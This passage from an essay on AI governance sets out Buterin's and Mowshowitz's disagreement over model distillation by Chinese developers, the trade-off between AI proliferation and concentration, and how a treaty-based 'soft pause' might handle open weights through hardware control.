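Buterin and Mowshowitz disagree about distillation, which Kratsios accused Moonshot of using to copy Anthropic's Fable. Buterin says he has sympathy for Chinese developers of open models and can't take the label "distillation attackers" very seriously. Mowshowitz calls the practice fraudulent and strongly favors preventing it. He thinks copying shrinks the American companies' lead, and that this lead makes some of AI's new abilities less terrifying. Buterin fears that countries will have to depend on those few companies. He notes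 that the companies' plans for sharing the gains from AI focus on people in their own country, and that nothing would require them to share with the rest of the world.

It is reasonable to fear both the spread of powerful AI and its concentration in a few hands. As in Buterin's debate with Verdon, guarding against either one tends to increase the other. Moonshot's filter appealed to Buterin because it seemed to avoid this choice, but it reduced the danger only modestly.

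Buterin and the safety advocates disagree less about central control than their rhetoric suggests. Plan A requires America and China to regulate AI jointly, and Buterin's soft pause requires a treaty with inspections. They differ on how much the authority should decide. Buterin wants it to be able to stop all large machines equally and do nothing else. A regulator that lets some projects continue has to judge which ones are safe, which gives it the kind of power over other people's work that he has opposed since 2023.

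Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so negotiators who wanted a lasting pause would have to restrict the publication of strong models before the pause began or control the hardware that runs them. Buterin prefers controlling the hardware, which would leave people free to publish and keep their models. During a pause, however, they could run those models only on machines allowed to stay on under the treaty.
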